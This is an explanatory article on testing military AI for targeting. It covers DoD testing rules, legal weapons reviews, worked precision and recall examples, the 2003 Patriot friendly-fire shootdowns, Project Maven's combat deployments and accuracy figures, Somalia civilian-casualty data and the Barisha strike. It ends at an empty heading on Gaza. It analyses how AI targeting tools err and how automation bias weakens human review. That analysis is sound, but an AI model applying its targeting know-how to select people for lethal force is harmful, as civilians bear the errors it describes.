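# Combat use as a substitute for testing military AI before deployment

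## How military AI is tested, and what combat can and cannot show

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to interpret sensor data, plan operations and direct weapons. Most of it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Two kinds directly affect who gets attacked. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for people to decide on. Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight, usually to a target an operator has selected. Over the past decade, armed forces have used such tools in wars in Gaza, Ukraine, Iran and elsewhere before they had finished testing them, or have used the war itself as the test.

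No trial is as realistic as combat, as people who defend this practice point out. But for combat to serve as a test, people also have to know what the right answer was and record failures as well as successes.

### From design to the field

The American system of weapons testing is among the best documented. It starts with the developmental test, which checks during design whether a system meets its technical specification. Engineers should find out at this stage if an image classifier misses tanks under trees, or if its answer changes when the picture gets slightly noisier. With older equipment, testers could work through the range of conditions and expect the system to behave the same way afterwards. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) abandons this approach for many AI components. A computer-vision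 model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which a person can interpret. Its outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter them, and its behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also change the configuration so often that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

Simulation helps somewhat, since a computer can run thousands of scenarios that no test range could stage. But a simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not think of, and learning systems can be sensitive to details that people would never notice. According to the guidebook, the armed services had not published any procedures for validating machine-learning models as of February 2025.

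In an operational test, ordinary users run the system in realistic conditions, ideally supervised by people independent of the developer. This can reveal problems that a bench test cannot, such as a data link that drops out or a tired crew that misreads the display. The US Department of Defense's operational testing office set out rules for testing AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see, so that developers can't tune the system to the test. The set must also include cases unlike anything in training. The manual excludes generative AI (such as chatbots and image generators) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test methods for them mature.

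An operational test examines the users as well as the machine. For decision-support software, the main safeguard is a person's review of the machine's output before force is used. The value of this review depends on how much time the reviewer has, what else they can see, and whether they can refuse. It also depends on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists this bias and the opacity of the models among the factors that weaken a commander's ability to apply the laws of war. In a trial, though not with live targets, testers can measure automation bias by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and counting how many the operators catch.

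The legal weapons review determines whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon at all. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended setting should fail. During the drafting of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, some states wanted an international body to review weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* recounts that this idea found little support. Article 36 of the treaty instead left each state to review its own weapons. The review must come before use in armed conflict, as SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in a compendium of nine countries' procedures. Parties to the treaty therefore cannot legally use combat to replace this review.

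Neither the United States nor Israel is a party. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, the United States reviews its weapons anyway, but Israel has not adopted the procedure.

Learning software fits the legal review badly because, unlike a rifle, it can change after the lawyers have looked at it. A model that its developers retrain every few weeks may not be the same weapon by the time anyone uses it. It is also unclear which tools need review, since some only rank targets and do not fire anything. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines what states must review and when. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), draws on the law on cyber weapons, which also change after release, to address when a learning tool needs a new review. Lawyers cannot judge whether a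 tool distinguishes soldiers from civilians without error rates from the earlier tests, so a state that skips those tests also undermines the review. SIPRI (2026) notes that legal reviews and assurance checks happen during procurement, which states are now speeding up for military AI.

Monitoring begins once the system enters service. The US Department of Defense's manual calls for a plan that specifies what would trigger new tests, for alerts when the data start to look different, and for a way to return to an earlier version. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testers, urge the department to test throughout a system's life instead of treating testing as a single event. Field data therefore have a recognised place in the official scheme, as an addition to earlier test results.

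### One example, five measures

Suppose a program scans 10,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front line, 500 of them military. It flags 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Civilian | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that a system flags, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 450 out of 925, or about 49%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the program wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in twenty, because civilian vehicles far outnumber targets.

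Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 94.75% here, but a program that flagged nothing would score 95%. The US Department of Defense's guidebook makes the same point with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is almost always right.

Suppose an armed force fires one weapon at each of the 925 flagged vehicles and hits 740. The hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike what they were aimed at, is 80%, regardless of how many of the vehicles are military. If the weapons hit military and civilian vehicles equally well, they hit 360 military vehicles and 380 civilian ones. The hit rate also leaves out the 50 military vehicles that the program missed.

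Developers can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. If they set the program to require stronger evidence before it flags something, precision usually rises and recall falls. Commanders and lawyers should decide which mix is acceptable, and the guidebook calls for testers to check that the training reflects that decision.

These calculations require ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what each vehicle was. Testers on a range have it because they parked the vehicles themselves. The results also depend on where the program is used. If the same program is moved to a district where only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, and its recall and 5% false alarm rate stay the same, it makes 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 15%. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on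 and those in which it is used. Snow, new camouflage or an unfamiliar make of truck can degrade performance more, because they change the error rates too.

### What a combat record leaves out

After a strike, an armed force may carry out a battle damage assessment, an examination of what was hit and with what effect. The assessment mostly covers what the force struck, which in the example is the 740 wrecks. Nobody counts the 50 military vehicles that the system missed, so nobody can work out recall. The 185 vehicles that the weapons missed have also left the area. In principle the force can still work out precision, but only if it establishes what each wreck used to be, often from the air and in territory the other side holds.

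The people who fired the weapons usually keep this record, and they have reasons to judge those weapons favourably. The best-known dispute over such a record concerns the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, in the Gulf War of 1991. The US Army produced two official studies of the system's performance, but two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used news video to dispute its success. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the technical arguments eight years after the war. It is harder to establish whether a burnt-out van carried fighters than whether a Patriot destroyed an incoming missile.

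The enemy also learns from the results and adapts. The US Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of drift, its word for the decline in a model's performance as conditions become less like the training data. A success rate from March may reflect decoys and jammers that are no longer used in June. Detecting the decline can require recording the model's inputs and outputs in ways that no single mission needs, so a unit under fire could easily stop recording them.

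Testers need many trials to show that an error is rare. If a system makes a certain error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing *n* cases in a row without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough error-free trials that a system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without an error. The smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* < 0.05 is 299, so the tester needs about 300 error-free trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. If one error occurs, showing that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 470 trials in all.

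A busy war can supply 300 strikes quickly, but the formula applies only if somebody checks every strike against ground truth, the strikes are independent and come from the conditions of interest, and the system stays the same throughout. The absence of a complaint does not show that a strike was free of error. If developers retrain the model every three weeks, the count strictly restarts each time, unless they can show that the change did not matter.

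### The argument for combat as a test

Test ranges also leave gaps, some of them worse than those left by combat use. No range can reproduce an opponent working constantly to defeat one particular device. Soldiers in an exercise use the jammers they were issued rather than switching to whatever worked last week, as soldiers do in war. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). If so, an armed force that waits for excellent test scores may be relying on the wrong measure.

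*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the US Army War College, makes the most forceful argument that validation on the battlefield produces better weapons than validation in a laboratory. Ruzic writes that Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while their adversaries adapt in six to eighteen months. A weapon can pass every review and still arrive after the threat it was built for has changed. Russian engineers change a drone within weeks of hearing from its operators that the range is too short or the radio link too weak. In Ruzic's account, sanctions and scarcity pushed Russia into choices that made its weapons more effective in practice.

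For a country under attack, delay means more deaths. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe Ukraine as short of soldiers along an 800-mile front and determined to replace them with machines where it can. Ukrainian officials have called the country a "war lab for the future". For Ukraine, the fair comparison is between an imperfect drone and what its troops have now, which may be an unguided shell or an infantryman in a trench. Two years of careful trials would mean casualties that don't appear in any test report. The same reasoning can apply to civilians if the new weapon is more accurate than the old one.

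Testing military AI in combat does not have to mean abandoning control. Ruzic proposes standing agreements with allies at war, American officials on site to collect data, and ethics boards that decide within 72 hours. This would partly repair the combat record, because someone at the front would be responsible for writing down failures.

The argument depends on its central claim, and the evidence for that claim is weaker than Ruzic's tone suggests. He concedes that in the Russian model technical reliability suffers, ethical oversight is minimal, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking failure rates. Without those rates, it is hard to show that the weapons improved. He relies on strike counts and on a hit rate of about 78% that Russia claims for one drone, the Lancet.

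His preferred measure, cost per effect, has the same flaw. He divides a programme's cost by its confirmed effects, such as targets destroyed, so a $30 million aircraft that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per effect and a $30,000 drone that destroys one costs $30,000. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, a force that counted every wreck would report 740 effects. Only 360 of them would be military vehicles, so the true cost of each would be about twice the reported one. The measure is reliable only if effects are confirmed against ground truth.

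Companies also have a commercial reason to use their products in combat. Bendett and Kirichenko note that they are seeking "battle-tested in Ukraine" credentials. The label shows that a product was used in the war, but it does not include an error rate.

The argument for using combat as a substitute for testing is strongest where combat reveals faults that nobody had imagined. A single failure is enough to prove that a fault exists, even if nobody knows how many times the system was used. Estimating how often the fault occurs, or showing that it is gone, requires systematic records of uses and failures, which are rarely kept in war.

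### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air defense system combines a radar, launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar tracks, using rules written by engineers rather than machine learning. In 1991 a software fault made a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia lose track of an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Congressional auditors published their findings in 1992 (reprinted in The Register, 2004).

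In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles. On 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

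The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first case in detail. The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them when it began its descent. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. A simpler set of codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had never loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and little idea of what else was in the sky.

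The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the ministry. Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory. The two figures may refer to different intervals, but the difference matters to any judgement of what the crew could have checked. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft turned if the crew had held fire.

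The US investigation found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reported that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is perhaps the most troubling part, because the procedures themselves were at fault. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley blames automation bias, which he attributes more to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders than to the two crews.

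Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine stopped ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. By that count, 18% of engagements were wrong (a precision of 82%). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the losses with some 41,000 coalition flights, or about one aircraft shot down per 20,000 flights. Both figures are correct. There were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny rate of false alarms made a large share of the engagements wrong, as with the civilian vehicles above. The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight clear intercepts and one probable intercept in nine attempts. But even nine out of nine successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

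Most of the problems the Patriot had in combat had already appeared in testing or training. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown that the system's software misclassified targets, and that neither software upgrades nor operator training fully dealt with this. Developers assumed that crews would make up for the software's mistakes, but no test ever checked that assumption. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Three deaths in the war added pressure to act.

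The inquiries were good partly because the victims had an air force to investigate on their behalf, which civilians on the far side of a front line seldom have. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and witness statements from both countries' personnel. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, placed the board's summary in the House of Commons library, but the full report of the American panel stayed classified.

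The British board made twelve recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added others, including an IFF check with controllers after every take-off and a cockpit warning that covers every way the equipment can fail. The US Army wrote new Patriot software and tried out a larger command post, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley's team observed the operational test of the new software and command post, for which the unit trained until summer 2006. In the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley reports that the request to release the software to the troops took little account of the problems with crews and training that the test had shown.

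## Project Maven's use in war and its accuracy tests, 2017 to 2025

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in April 2017, relies on computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects from labelled pictures, whereas the Patriot's computer classified aircraft by rules that engineers had written. The department was collecting far more drone video than its staff could watch. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

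The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson also wrote *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the programme. Outsiders depend heavily on her book because the programme's budget is secret and reporters have for years been unable to obtain records under the Freedom of Information Act. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, raises the possibility that the people who ran Maven sometimes gave her a selective account.

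Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, had about eight months to collect footage, train models and get them onto military networks. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that some of the team said they cut corners wherever they could. Cukor would not let them break the law, but he minded less if they broke policy.

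### From an image to a strike order

Maven's first models examined video one frame at a time. The team trained them on many labelled aerial images of people, cars and types of building. When part of a new frame matched these examples closely enough, the software boxed and labelled it, then tried to follow the object into the next frame. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the team paired the models with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that worked out an object's coordinates and put it on a map. Analysts, who had previously done this by hand, now checked the labels and corrected the wrong ones, which also gave the models new training examples. In 2020 the team began training models on satellite images as well, because satellites are harder for an enemy to shoot down or jam than drones.

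These labels describe what an object looks like. A model can correctly label a truck, but whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what.

Cukor also wanted a single map on which an officer could click on a detection and send its coordinates to a weapon. He first hoped that Google would build it. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, is an AI decision-support system that now runs in every US combatant command.

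*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When the user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, taking into account time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same window. Previously, staff had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

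Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, adds that the software sends each request up the chain of command for approval and can store battle damage assessments. The department could in principle use such a record to calculate precision, because it contains the flag, the decision and the result. People have similarly argued to Manson that tagging every piece of data makes the military more accountable, but she thinks that depends on how the military uses the record.

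A person still makes the final decision to strike, but people do less of the work leading up to it. In 2023 and 2024 Manson found that the military's decision cycle had people at six points. The Maven Smart System was replacing them at three and turning them into supervisors at one. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which Manson reads as a weaker promise than the "human in the loop" that military leaders often mention. Kraus recounts that one officer described going through the algorithm's conclusions with "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approving conclusions this way might be harmless if nearly all of them were right. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's concern that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

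### The first deployments, December 2017

In December 2017, the military began using the models in war, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, to process video from a small drone called the ScanEagle. Government Executive reported that after a few days the models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. The team changed the algorithm six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80%.

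Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, called this "prototype warfare". The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that the training footage had not shown. Shanahan's remedy for this distribution shift was to refine the algorithm during the first five days of a real deployment, which in effect moved the last part of the developmental test into the war.

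The rise from 60% to 80% is hard to interpret. "Correctly identified" could mean precision or something closer to recall. The people who adjusted the model also reported its score, and Government Executive does not mention any footage held back for scoring. A model tuned for a week to one valley's scrub and animals may also lose much of the gain in the next valley.

Manson's book gives much lower figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures do not necessarily contradict Shanahan's, since his 80% came after a week of local adjustment. Nobody has tied the lower figures to a particular country.

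That December, the team also took Maven to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used. The United States had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab there for over a decade with raids and drone strikes. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". The armed services were resisting Maven, and someone on the team knew a commander in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) quotes Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, telling Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. These are poor reasons for choosing a test site, because people are less likely to investigate and record mistakes in a place where mistakes attract little attention.

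The software worked badly in Somalia at first. The models assessed each frame separately and might detect a person in one frame but miss them in the next, so the boxes marking detections flickered. The models also picked up everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and soon disconnected the tool. Maven then sent a contractor who knew the analysts' work. He worked alongside them for free, persuaded them to try again and helped to adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

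The analysts' opinion began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of them had seen. That was a single success, and Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, a precision below 50%. This is the figure most closely linked to Somalia. Shabibi writes that the team first trained the models on footage from Somalia, while Government Executive reports that the footage came from the Middle East. If Shabibi is right, the models were trained for conditions like those in Somalia, and the figures below 30% may describe somewhere else.

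CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) described Project Maven as a completed crash programme. But by Manson's account, it stayed "extremely shonky" for years, though it reached more than 60 sites in 2018.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that collects reports of civilian harm from air strikes. It looks for signs of Maven's effect in casualty records by comparing the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny lists the article's counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

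| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher death rate accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths.

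Even this higher rate may be partly due to chance. One strike in seven is about 9 of the 64, and one in five is about 31 of the 153. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap this large would still arise about one time in four.

A bigger problem is that the US government changed its rules for strikes in the same year. Until 2017 the military needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened these requirements. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules should lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even if the analysts' software stays the same. If Maven had encouraged reckless targeting, both numbers would also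 have risen, so comparing them before and after its arrival cannot separate the two causes.

The timing also suggests that the rise began before Maven. The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If that count is comparable with Shabibi's, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes fell in the other twelve months of the period, nearly all of them in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled before the models reached Baledogle. The analysts there disconnected the tool for a while after it arrived, so it is very unlikely to have driven the first strikes that followed.

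A longer baseline reverses the result, so the answer depends heavily on which years one compares. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars figures for whole presidencies. Trump's first administration had 276 strikes or ground operations and at least 134 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.49 per action. The Bush and Obama administrations had 67 actions and at least 59 deaths, or 0.88 per action. These totals mix ground raids with air strikes, and the early numbers are small, so they do not show that Maven saved lives.

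Shabibi points out that a tool for finding more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but he does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is fair, although the looser rules could have hidden an improvement as easily as they could have caused the increase. The Pentagon could settle much of this by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

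The two sides also disagree about how many civilians died. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child whom it killed in April 2018. Airwars counts at least 79 deaths in just the two years after Maven arrived. Its counts also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of the pre-2019 information came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and that it is getting harder to establish which country carried out a strike. But if the military recognises only two casualties, it has almost no errors to learn from.

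When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir for comment, a spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that the US military was now better prepared to win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". The reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, did not include an error rate. The article carried no response from the Pentagon.

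### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 US special forces raided a compound in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, targeting Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

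Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. According to Shabibi, the US military rejected Barakat's claim. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

A test of the model would count this detection as correct, because the software found a real vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, a judgement the commander made during a raid. Better recall can therefore increase civilian harm, because a person must identify each additional object the software finds, often within seconds, and might never have known about it before Maven. The most useful facts for judging the human review would be what the commander could see of the vehicle and how long he had. The second Pentagon review may contain them.

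Central Command first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after American attacks in Iraq. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. Airwars writes that the strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians and that the department later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars identified the casualty as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether the software had mislabelled anything.

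Maven's supporters argue that people make worse mistakes without such tools. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike in which Maven had no part killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on military drone feeds. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Kraus quotes a Google engineer who opposed the project and complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus answers that AI might spot civilians whom people miss, which seems right, since it spotted the man in the bushes. But faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes, and tests can show whether the machine is worse than a human.

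### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The best opportunity to measure Maven's accuracy came from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. One evening in summer 2020, at its base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. The Army had put the tank there, so it knew what the program should find. The soldiers checked the picture and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces this scene from a Bloomberg article.

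The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco followed the programme in 2023 and 2024 and interviewed the people involved. Every 90 days the developers delivered a new version, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the developers used the soldiers' complaints to work on the next version. The exercises also served as operational tests, and an outside company, the MORSE Corporation, tested the system continuously alongside them.

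Project Maven's use led to some safety practices. When the weather changed and an algorithm got worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also learned to switch off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This was better than the practice of Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust their system. But it works only if operators can tell that accuracy has dropped, which is easier with practice targets than with an enemy who is hiding. Developers also replace each version so quickly that it is hard to collect much evidence about it.

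Probasco's best-known result is that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The comparison measures efficiency, which was also how the corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged the project's progress. It does not show whether the 20 people picked worse targets than the 2,000. It also compares an exercise with a war, and some of the reduction in staff may come from twenty years of better networks and satellites rather than from AI.

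Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is slightly more than the minute the Patriot crew had, according to the British account, before it shot down the Tornado, but each person would have to make 50 decisions in a row.

### Where the 60% and 84% come from

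The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024 on the 18th Airborne Corps. As Nordot repeats them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Bloomberg published these figures two years before the war in Iran began in 2026, so some later articles are wrong to present them as results from that war.

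Taken literally, the figures are close to recall, the share of real tanks found. Of 500 tanks, soldiers would find 420 and the software 300, or 150 in snow. The figures don't include how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, so nobody can calculate its precision from them, meaning the share of objects it labels as tanks that are tanks. Precision is the measure that matters for a civilian whose lorry the software could mistake for a tank.

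The importance of the gap between the software's 60% and the soldiers' 84% depends on how they divide the work. Assuming their mistakes are independent, soldiers who look only at what the software has flagged would find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50% of the tanks. That is fewer than they would find alone, because they never see the 40% that the software missed. Under the same assumption, if both look at every image and either can raise the alarm, they miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, and find 94%. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since snow and camouflage make a tank harder for both to see, so the true figure would probably be below 94%.

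The military bought Maven because people cannot look at every image. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures. If nobody would otherwise have opened an image, analyzing it with 60% accuracy is much better than not analyzing it at all. The case for using Maven as a first filter is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to replace an analyst who is already watching. But a filter also produces false alarms, and someone needs time to reject them.

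The drop in accuracy in snow matches what happened in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to find Russian targets with Maven, but the models were not ready for Ukraine, for snow or for tanks. Bateman and Manson describe how the Americans gathered more satellite images and got technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the corps, later said that "this became our laboratory". The tank column was an unusually convenient first sample, because armoured vehicles in a column on a road are much easier to find and label than dispersed ones under trees. Nobody can derive an error rate from the daily counts, which show only how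 much the system produced.

CSIS says that performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023–2024 exercises and that features then in development are now in use across the armed services. It also says the system speeds up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no newer accuracy figure to support either claim. The improvement is plausible, because computer vision in general has got much better and Maven has far more data than it did. But the 60% and 84% figures are too old for critics or defenders to use as evidence about the present system.

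The department has also adapted Maven's models to recognise Chinese warships, intending to run them on drones. In video demonstrations, the models could sometimes identify a Chinese destroyer. But spray on the lens could make the software lose a ship it was tracking, and engineers had trouble fitting the models onto different companies' drones. People in the military told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water, than in a city. This is statistically sound only if civilian ships really have left the area, because most of the remaining ships are then hostile and even a mediocre model will have high precision.

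### The Air Force's overconfident model, 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. He did not say that it belonged to Maven. The program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing the scene at a slant. When the testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time. According to the Defense One news story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence was still 90%, which made it "confidently wrong".

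Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 answers with a score of 90% are correct. A person who reviewed 100 of this program's answers would have expected 10 mistakes and got about 75. Misleadingly high scores encourage automation bias, when low scores would have warned the reviewer to look more carefully. Operators could not have solved the problem by accepting only answers with high scores, because the wrong answers had high scores too.

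Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. The story also cites researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings, who calls AI "brittle" when it fails outside a narrow set of conditions. Makers of driverless cars deal with brittleness by collecting more pictures. This is harder for armed forces, which have few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, so developers increasingly generate artificial images.

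Simpson described a test in which the Air Force changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, though Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". The testers knew the right answers, so they could compare the program's confidence with its accuracy.

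## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

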